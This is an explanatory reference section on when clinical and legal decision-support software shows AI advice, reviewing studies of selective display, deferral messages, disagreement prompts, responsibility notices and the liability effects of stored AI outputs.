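A pop-up that opens with the chart interrupts every clinician, including those already dealing with the problem. Selective display reduces interruptions by showing advice only in cases that meet a rule. The rule also determines what professionals can infer when no advice appears.

### Three rules for selective display

Suppose a program estimates the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray.

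| Rule | Procedure | What no advice means |
|---|---|---|
| Show confident advice | 1. The program estimates the chance of pneumonia. 2. If it is above 90% or below 10%, the screen shows the answer. 3. Otherwise the screen stays blank. | The program was unsure |
| Hand over uncertain cases | 1. The program estimates the chance of pneumonia. 2. If it is between 10% and 90%, a message asks the physician to decide alone. 3. Otherwise the screen shows the answer. | The program was unsure, and the physician knows it |
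| Show disagreement | 1. The physician records an answer. 2. The software compares it with the program's. 3. If they differ, a prompt asks the physician to reconsider. 4. If they match, nothing appears. | The program gave the same answer |

The first two rules depend on well-calibrated confidence, and neither protects against wrong advice given with high confidence. The disagreement rule works only if the physician records a judgment first, because the software otherwise has nothing to compare its advice with. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option for language models to ask for missing information about the patient. It treats this separately from handing the case to a clinician, since a model's confidence may be low only because nobody has entered the blood results.

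### Estimating when advice will help

None of these rules tests directly whether advice improves the decision. A physician may ignore confident advice or misuse it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe a way to estimate the benefit from an experiment that provides advice at random. Researchers compare decisions with and without advice in similar cases:

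Expected gain = harm from errors without advice − harm from errors with advice

The software then shows advice only in the kinds of case where advice is expected to help. Suppose physicians decide 100 similar cases without advice and another 100 with it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 22 | 24 |
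| Total harm if a false alarm is half as bad as a miss | 17 | 16 |

The software should withhold the advice if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but show it if a false alarm is half as bad. A rule for when to show advice therefore depends on a value judgment, as a risk cut-off does, and the physician is even less likely to notice the judgment in this rule.

Researchers can't count how often judges demand cash bail unnecessarily, because nobody learns how those people would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment still lets researchers calculate how much advice changes that number, because the cases with advice and the cases without it include about the same share of people who would behave well if released without bail. If judges who see advice release four fewer of these people without bail per 100 cases, they must have demanded bail unnecessarily from four more.

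Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. At randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a risk tool's scores and its recommendation for or against cash bail. Decisions made with the recommendation differed from it in about 25% of cases, compared with about 30% for decisions made without it, but they were no more accurate. The best rule the researchers found was to show the recommendation only when several risk scores were high. This would prevent about one wrong decision per 100 cases compared with never showing it.

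### Learning from a person's first judgment

A rule can also depend on what the person has just decided. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a program to apply such a rule, using 6,250 earlier predictions by lay people about whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. For each prediction, the program learned whether the person or a risk algorithm had been closer to the truth. This target is simpler than the one Ben-Michael and colleagues use because it leaves out how people respond to advice.

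Noti and Chen then asked 1,096 online workers to make 50 such predictions each. Everyone first gave their own estimate. Some never saw the algorithm's estimate, some always saw it, and some saw it at random. Others saw it only when the trained program selected it, and others only when it was more accurate than their own. This last condition used the known outcomes, so no working system could reproduce it.

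| | Never | Always | At random | Program's selection | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.653 |
| Average weight of advice | – | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| False alarms among defendants who kept the terms | 53% | 38% | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| Misses among defendants who broke them | 36% | 42% | 44% | 51% | 38% |

The trained program showed advice in 37% of predictions, and people did better with it than when they always saw advice. But they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms, so whether showing advice selectively was an improvement depends on how serious a miss is.

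Randomly timed advice influenced people almost as much as well-timed advice did. Within the random group, people who saw advice less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people value rare advice more. However, they could not rule out other reasons for the large gap between occasional and constant advice. If rarity makes advice persuasive, a poorly chosen rule for when to show advice could increase overreliance in the few cases where it appears.

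Showing advice only in some cases seemed to preserve people's own way of judging. The algorithm never predicted zero risk for a defendant. People who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero risk in their first answers, although their zero-risk predictions were more accurate than their average. People who saw advice only in some cases still predicted zero risk 11% of the time, about as often as those who had no advice.

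### When the software hands a decision back

Researchers often evaluate deferral by combining the program's past answers in some cases with professionals' unaided answers in the rest. This assumes that a professional who receives a deferral message decides as if there were no program. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians.

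The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They worked on three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw the AI's estimated likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about the patient. The table covers only the conditions for which the software withheld a prediction or would have withheld one.

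| | No AI | Prediction shown, usually wrong | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment of patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| No treatment for patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The message prevented the unnecessary treatment that wrong predictions caused, but clinicians left as many patients untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a clinician may treat only the heart failure.

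The experiment was also unrealistic because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A working system would leave some wrong predictions on the screen. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed almost no increase in missed treatment, which suggests that people can learn what the message means. But these clinicians were older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

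### What a prompt and silence mean in 1,000 cases

Under the disagreement rule, a professional who sees no advice can infer that the program agrees. Suppose a professional and a program each answer a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases. They disagree in 60, and the program is right in 20 of those. They are both wrong in 30 of the cases where they agree.

| | Cases | Professional's first answer is right |
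|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| Silence | 940 | 910 (97%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |

A prompt justifies rechecking an answer but is a poor reason to change it. Switching every time would correct 20 wrong answers but introduce 40 new errors. Prompts help only if the professional accepts correct ones at more than twice the rate of incorrect ones. For example, accepting 15 of the 20 correct prompts and 5 of the 40 incorrect ones would add 10 right answers overall.

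When no prompt appears, the chance that the professional is right rises only from 95% to 97%. Of the professional's 50 mistakes, 30 happen in these cases, and a professional who takes silence as approval has no reason to look for them. If relying on the program's check made the professional careless enough to make ten more mistakes that the program also made, the gain from the prompts would disappear.

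### The safety net in German breast screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a disagreement prompt in routine use. Their study, PRAIM, covered 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

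The software has a "safety net" for scans that its model rates as highly suspicious. A radiologist first reads the scan without seeing that rating. If the radiologist calls the scan unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The model rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
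| A radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The screening site recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

The alert appeared for fewer than 1% of women, and radiologists accepted it 48% of the time. At least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer. That share is low, but a missed cancer can do far more harm than a second look. Recalls after an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group.

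Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. But the second reader might have caught some of them, since one suspicious reading is enough to call a conference. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The outcomes of the 1,156 rejected alerts were unknown. Some rejections probably spared healthy women a recall and others may have left a cancer undetected, so the researchers planned a follow-up after two to three years.

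Overall, radiologists using the AI software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose which scans to read with the software. Some used it mainly for scans that it had already tagged "normal" in the worklist.

Those tags were a second form of selective display, and they appeared before radiologists read the scans. The model tagged 59% of the AI group's scans as normal. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read these, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net rating. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged scans, or about 13 per 100,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists did not use the AI software, the rate was 23 per 100,000 among scans that the model rated the same way. The difference is of borderline statistical significance,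 and the groups were not randomly assigned, but it is consistent with the tags making some radiologists less watchful.

About 39% of the AI group's scans fell between the model's two cut-offs, so they received neither a tag nor an alert. A radiologist who read one of these scans as unsuspicious could have mistaken the missing alert for agreement, although the model had not classified the scan.

A screening programme can also have someone else review the cases where AI disagrees with the radiologists. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which AI checks mammograms after the usual two readers and flags some for further review. The radiologists don't have to reconsider their own answers, but they no longer make the final decision on the flagged cases.

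### Traffic-light warnings at Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a more graded warning system that Penda Health uses at its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. When an officer completes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the entry. A green tick means the check raised no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice the officer can ignore, but the officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

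Penda originally considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda therefore moved the check so that it runs whenever the officer leaves a field. The officer still records a judgment before the check runs, but has not yet defended it to anyone.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool also led officers to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI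 funded the study.

The study shows that a green tick should give little reassurance. The table gives the share of records in which the physicians found an error, broken down by the tool's last rating. It includes officers without access, for whom the software recorded ratings without showing them.

| Last rating | History and examination | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
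| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

One in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green rating contained an error. For tests, the colour made no detectable difference. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are approximate. Penda had added the green tick because officers who saw nothing kept waiting in case a warning was coming. The tick solved that problem, but it looks more like approval than a blank screen does.

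Showing officers the red warnings made little difference at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red rating, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Korom and colleagues recognise that officers may have missed an unresolved warning, not read it or deliberately rejected it. An officer with a good reason to reject the advice would still have looked worse in the comparison.

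*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, run between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts again rated the records of officers with the tool more highly. Most patients got better anyway, so the effect of better records and decisions on short-term recovery may be too small for a trial of this size to detect.

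The trial also examined what officers did after 1,000 red warnings. Experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. The experts therefore often considered it unjustified to follow only part of the advice.

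### Less practice at weighing advice

Professionals who rarely see advice have few chances to learn when to trust it. If the PRAIM alerts were spread evenly over the 110 radiologists in the AI group, each would have seen about one a month. A radiologist learns fairly soon whether an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, but may wait years to learn whether a rejected alert had flagged a real cancer.

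The advice professionals see is also unrepresentative. In the example of 1,000 cases, the program is right 93% of the time overall but in only a third of its prompts. A professional who sees only the prompts may conclude that the program is poor and start dismissing them unread, as happens with alert fatigue. Showing only confident advice, by contrast, makes the program look more accurate than it is. Software could correct both impressions by reporting the program's results on all cases, including those where it showed no advice.

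Showing advice only in some cases may help people get better at making the decision themselves. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who received selected advice increasingly gave first estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's, and the program then showed them advice less often. Their estimates improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants did. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red rating fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the ratings, but did not fall among the others. The officers who saw the ratings may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes that the tool was less likely to rate red.

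### Effects on dissent and ownership

The studies measured reliance and dissent. German radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, so an alert that appears after professionals have reached a judgment does not necessarily make them change it. At Penda, officers ignored many warnings until managers began comparing their rates. Neither study tested the same advice when it was always visible, so their results don't establish whether showing it only in some cases made disagreement easier or harder.

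Prompts may still feel like criticism, because professionals who see advice only when it contradicts their decision never see it confirm a good one. One Penda officer complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even when the notes explained that the patient could not keep medicine down. The rating applied to the treatment plan, but the officer described it as a personal grade. In PRAIM, radiologists could call a scan suspicious without facing a prompt, but had to confirm an unsuspicious reading if it went against the model's advice. This could make recalling a woman feel like the safer choice, even to a radiologist who thinks her scan is normal.

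None of these studies measured ownership. When the software shows no advice, professionals probably still feel that the decision is their own, because they made it before the software checked it and no advice changed it. But they might feel less answerable for it if they believe the software would have caught a mistake. Researchers would need to measure ownership and answerability separately in cases where the software showed advice, cases where it checked the decision but showed none, and cases that professionals knew it would not check.

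When a prompt changes a decision, the professional can at least see what the advice contributed. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and made a referral that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, crediting AI Consult even though she had examined the child and made the referral herself.

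## Responsibility notices and the record of disagreement

Software can remind professionals that they will be held accountable for a decision. It can also keep a copy of its advice, so that a manager, a patient's lawyer or a court can later check whether the professional followed it. Either feature could make professionals more or less willing to disagree with the same advice.

### Assigning responsibility in a diagnosis experiment

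In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination and rated their confidence. They then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and its reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the software prompted the physician to choose whether to revise.

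The control group saw nothing about responsibility. The other groups read a statement about it before they started and saw a matching reminder as they worked through the cases. One version gave the physician full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the AI's side. The third, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, reminded physicians of their accountability when they disagreed with ChatGPT.

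| | No notice | Full responsibility | Equal responsibility | Prompt at disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnoses | 59.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points | 15.0 | 19.3 | 38.3 | 4.0 |

The disagreement prompt raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). The full-responsibility notice made no detectable difference. Accuracy was lower with the equal-responsibility notice, which could be due to chance, but physicians in that group were clearly worse calibrated.

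If the gaps are mostly overconfidence, adding them to the accuracy figures gives a rough estimate of each group's average confidence: about 74% without a notice, 79% with full responsibility, 88% with equal responsibility and 76% with the prompt. The equal-responsibility group had the highest estimated confidence and the lowest accuracy. On this reading, the prompt improved calibration by making physicians right more often, with little change in how sure they felt.

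Physicians who saw the prompt and those in the equal-responsibility group both agreed with ChatGPT more than the control group did, and revised their diagnoses more often. The prompt therefore did not make physicians more willing to disagree. The two groups did not differ significantly on either measure, but their accuracy differed by 22 points, so they must have differed in which diagnoses they revised or what they changed them to. Liu and Wu do not report how often ChatGPT was right, so the prompt could have reduced underreliance, overreliance or both.

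Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing diffused responsibility, meaning that physicians left part of the thinking to the AI because they felt less answerable for the result. They did not measure felt responsibility, so this explanation is untested. Their closest measure of ownership was whether physicians credited the diagnoses to themselves. Physicians in both the equal-responsibility group and the prompt group took less of the credit and found the work less demanding. The prompt group did well and the equal-responsibility group did badly, so taking less credit can't by itself explain poor decisions. The prompt group may even have felt less ownership of its diagnoses than the control group, although it was the most accurate.

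The groups were small, and no real patient depended on the answers. Physicians also knew which statement they had read, and some may have taken a prompt about disagreement as a hint to change their answer. Liu and Wu warn that the effect could fade in daily use, as happens with other alerts that appear too often.

### A notice about responsibility in hiring

A hiring experiment at the University of Graz in Austria did measure felt responsibility. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to play human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how well each fitted the job. The dashboard rated two applicants too highly and one too low, because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only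 by opening the applicants' individual pages.

Everyone first read printed instructions for the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check its ratings. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

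| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I controlled the dashboard's assessment as I felt responsible" (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

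The notice made participants feel more responsible, whereas the order of work had no detectable effect on felt responsibility in Langer and colleagues' hiring experiment. But participants who read the notice did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. They said they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, but according to the software's log, they checked about as much as the group with basic instructions. The full statement also mentioned data protection law, which only this group had read about, so some participants may have been recalling the notice.

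The warning about errors led people to open more pages. They also rated their decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did, but they did not choose more suitable applicants. Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only fairly large effects, of around 0.7 standard deviations.

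Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, appear to analyse the same experiment. The number of participants, their average age, the two jobs, the dashboard and the planted mistakes all match, and Kupfer is a co-author. They found that participants who spread their attention evenly over the applicants chose better than those who concentrated on a few, and that applicants at the top of the AI's ranking got the most attention. Eighteen participants made at least one of their two selections without opening any applicant's page, and all of those selections contained errors. Neither the notice of responsibility nor the warning changed the relationship between how people searched and how well they chose.

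The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about responsibility notices, and they agree on them. They differ slightly on the warning about errors, which Malin and colleagues found was related to the quality of the selections. Their analysis used a different measure of quality and left out selections that people made without opening any pages, which may explain the difference.

### Whether the timing of a notice matters

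Timing cannot explain any difference between the two hiring papers, because participants read the same notice at the same point. It might help explain why the disagreement prompt worked in Liu and Wu's experiment and the Graz notice did not. A physician who sees the reminder at a disagreement has one diagnosis to reconsider, while someone who reads about their responsibility before opening the dashboard has ten applicants to check and no indication of where to start.

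But repeating a notice during the work isn't enough, since the physicians with full responsibility also saw reminders in the cases and did no better than the control group. The control group also learned when ChatGPT disagreed and had the chance to revise, so the difference must have come from the prompt's wording or from seeing a reminder only when it was relevant. To separate the two, an experiment would have to show the same words to some physicians in every case and to others only when ChatGPT disagreed.

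Kupfer and colleagues offer two other reasons why their notice may have failed. People in a laboratory already expect evaluation, so a notice adds little. Earlier research found that performance improves when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. The Graz notice covered both, since participants expected questions about their reasoning. In flight-simulator experiments by Skitka and colleagues, which the paper cites, people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy checked the automated advice more and made better decisions. Responsibility can therefore affect behaviour, but a paragraph of instructions may be too weak to create that effect.

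### What a stored record reveals

A responsibility notice tells professionals that they are answerable for their decisions, and a stored record lets other people hold them accountable. How much a reviewer can learn depends on what the system keeps.

| The system keeps | A reviewer can later tell |
|---|---|
| The final decision | Whether it turned out to be right |
| The program's output | Whether the professional departed from it |
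| The professional's first judgment, with the time | Whether they had judged the case before seeing the advice |
| The professional's reasons | Why they accepted or rejected the advice |
| The program's error rate | How often rejecting such advice would be right |

A record with only the first two items shows that a professional disagreed with the program but includes nothing that might justify the disagreement. Some hospitals' systems are close to this. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on archived images. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they reject a finding, which Parikh and Lexa say can slow them down and cause resentment.

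If only those who disagree have to write an explanation, agreeing is quicker. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends that clinicians record their reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice. This would remove the difference in effort but require more writing. Sokol also reports that the first negligence claims to name AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles such claims against England's public health service.

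Clinicians see both a risk and a benefit in such records. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while two thought AI tools could document the reasons for a treatment and so help defend it. One GP in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a British survey, feared that a patient "will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* found similar worries about psychiatric tools, including ones that flag a risk of suicide.

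### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that these fears are reasonable. The study of more than 1,300 people by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mentioned at the start of this reference, used two cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality, one involving a brain bleed and the other a fatal lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when an AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. In both cases, fewer jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

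The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result each time. A stored AI output therefore gives the radiologist some protection if it matches the mistake, but adds to the blame if it contradicts the mistake. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. This rate matters because most of an AI's flags can be false alarms. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 45 of the bleeds and 95 of the 950 normal scans, so 95 of its 140 flags (68%) are false alarms. Radiologists using it have to reject most of its flags. A jury sees only the one rejection that went wrong, and without the error rate it may assume the AI's flags are nearly always right.

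Lawyers could also choose between two accurate error rates. The patient's lawyer could say that the AI wrongly flags only 10% of normal scans, while the radiologist's lawyer could say that 68% of its flags are wrong. A hospital that stores the AI's output would give a fairer picture by storing both figures with it.

A follow-up experiment used the same brain-bleed case to compare one reading of the scan with two. After a single reading, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. Adding a first reading without the AI lowered that share by about 22 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval 11 to 33), but more than half the jurors still sided against the radiologist.

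The experiment did not examine the jurors' reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this seems unlikely because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Jurors may have valued the independent first reading or thought that looking twice was more careful. In practice, a radiologist could benefit from reading twice only if the system had recorded the first reading and its time. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether two readings reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

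Courts that rely on expert witnesses might be more forgiving. Tacconelli and colleagues included German physicians in their chemotherapy experiment because the opinions of court-appointed experts are often decisive in German malpractice cases. The physicians rated their fictional colleague's decisions as more reasonable than US lay people did, by an average of 0.67 points on the seven-point scale. But they too were harder on a colleague who rejected standard advice. The US results matched those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which used the same scenario in March 2020, so the US pattern predates the spread of AI chatbots.

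### Agreeing with the AI for self-protection

These experiments measured how other people assign blame. They did not directly measure whether professionals feel that a decision is their own, or what professionals do when they expect blame. Defensive agreement, in which a professional follows advice they doubt because rejecting it would look bad later, is therefore a prediction based on the jurors' answers.

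The prediction is plausible because a radiologist who doubts a flagged bleed can order another scan at little personal risk, but could be sued for dismissing the flag. Bernstein expects some clinicians to respond with extra scans and examinations, which raise costs and worry patients. These clinicians could then avoid a recorded disagreement without being persuaded that the flag was correct.

There is some evidence of this behaviour, but not of the motive. A radiologist interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* had asked a colleague to look at some young patients' X-rays "only because" the AI had marked them as abnormal, and would otherwise have reported them as normal. The radiologist did not mention legal risk, and may have been less sure after seeing the AI's finding.

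Low trust in AI does not rule out defensive agreement either. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 33 said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These answers suggest that radiologists are hard to persuade, but a radiologist who agrees with the AI defensively, without being persuaded, could give the same answer.

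Knowing that others will see the record could also lead professionals to reject good advice to look independent. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that concern about one's image could increase or reduce the use of AI. In its experiment, online workers classified images with AI recommendations. Their decisions were distorted by concern about how someone they had only just met would view their choices, and they did the task less well as a result.

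Defensive agreement would probably affect the parts of ownership differently. A radiologist who orders a scan only to avoid blame knows the order does not reflect their own reading, yet may feel more answerable for it. To test this, researchers could tell some radiologists that the hospital keeps the AI's output and tell others that the hospital deletes it. Both groups would see the same right and wrong advice and report, for each decision, whether it reflected their own reasoning and whether they felt responsible for it.
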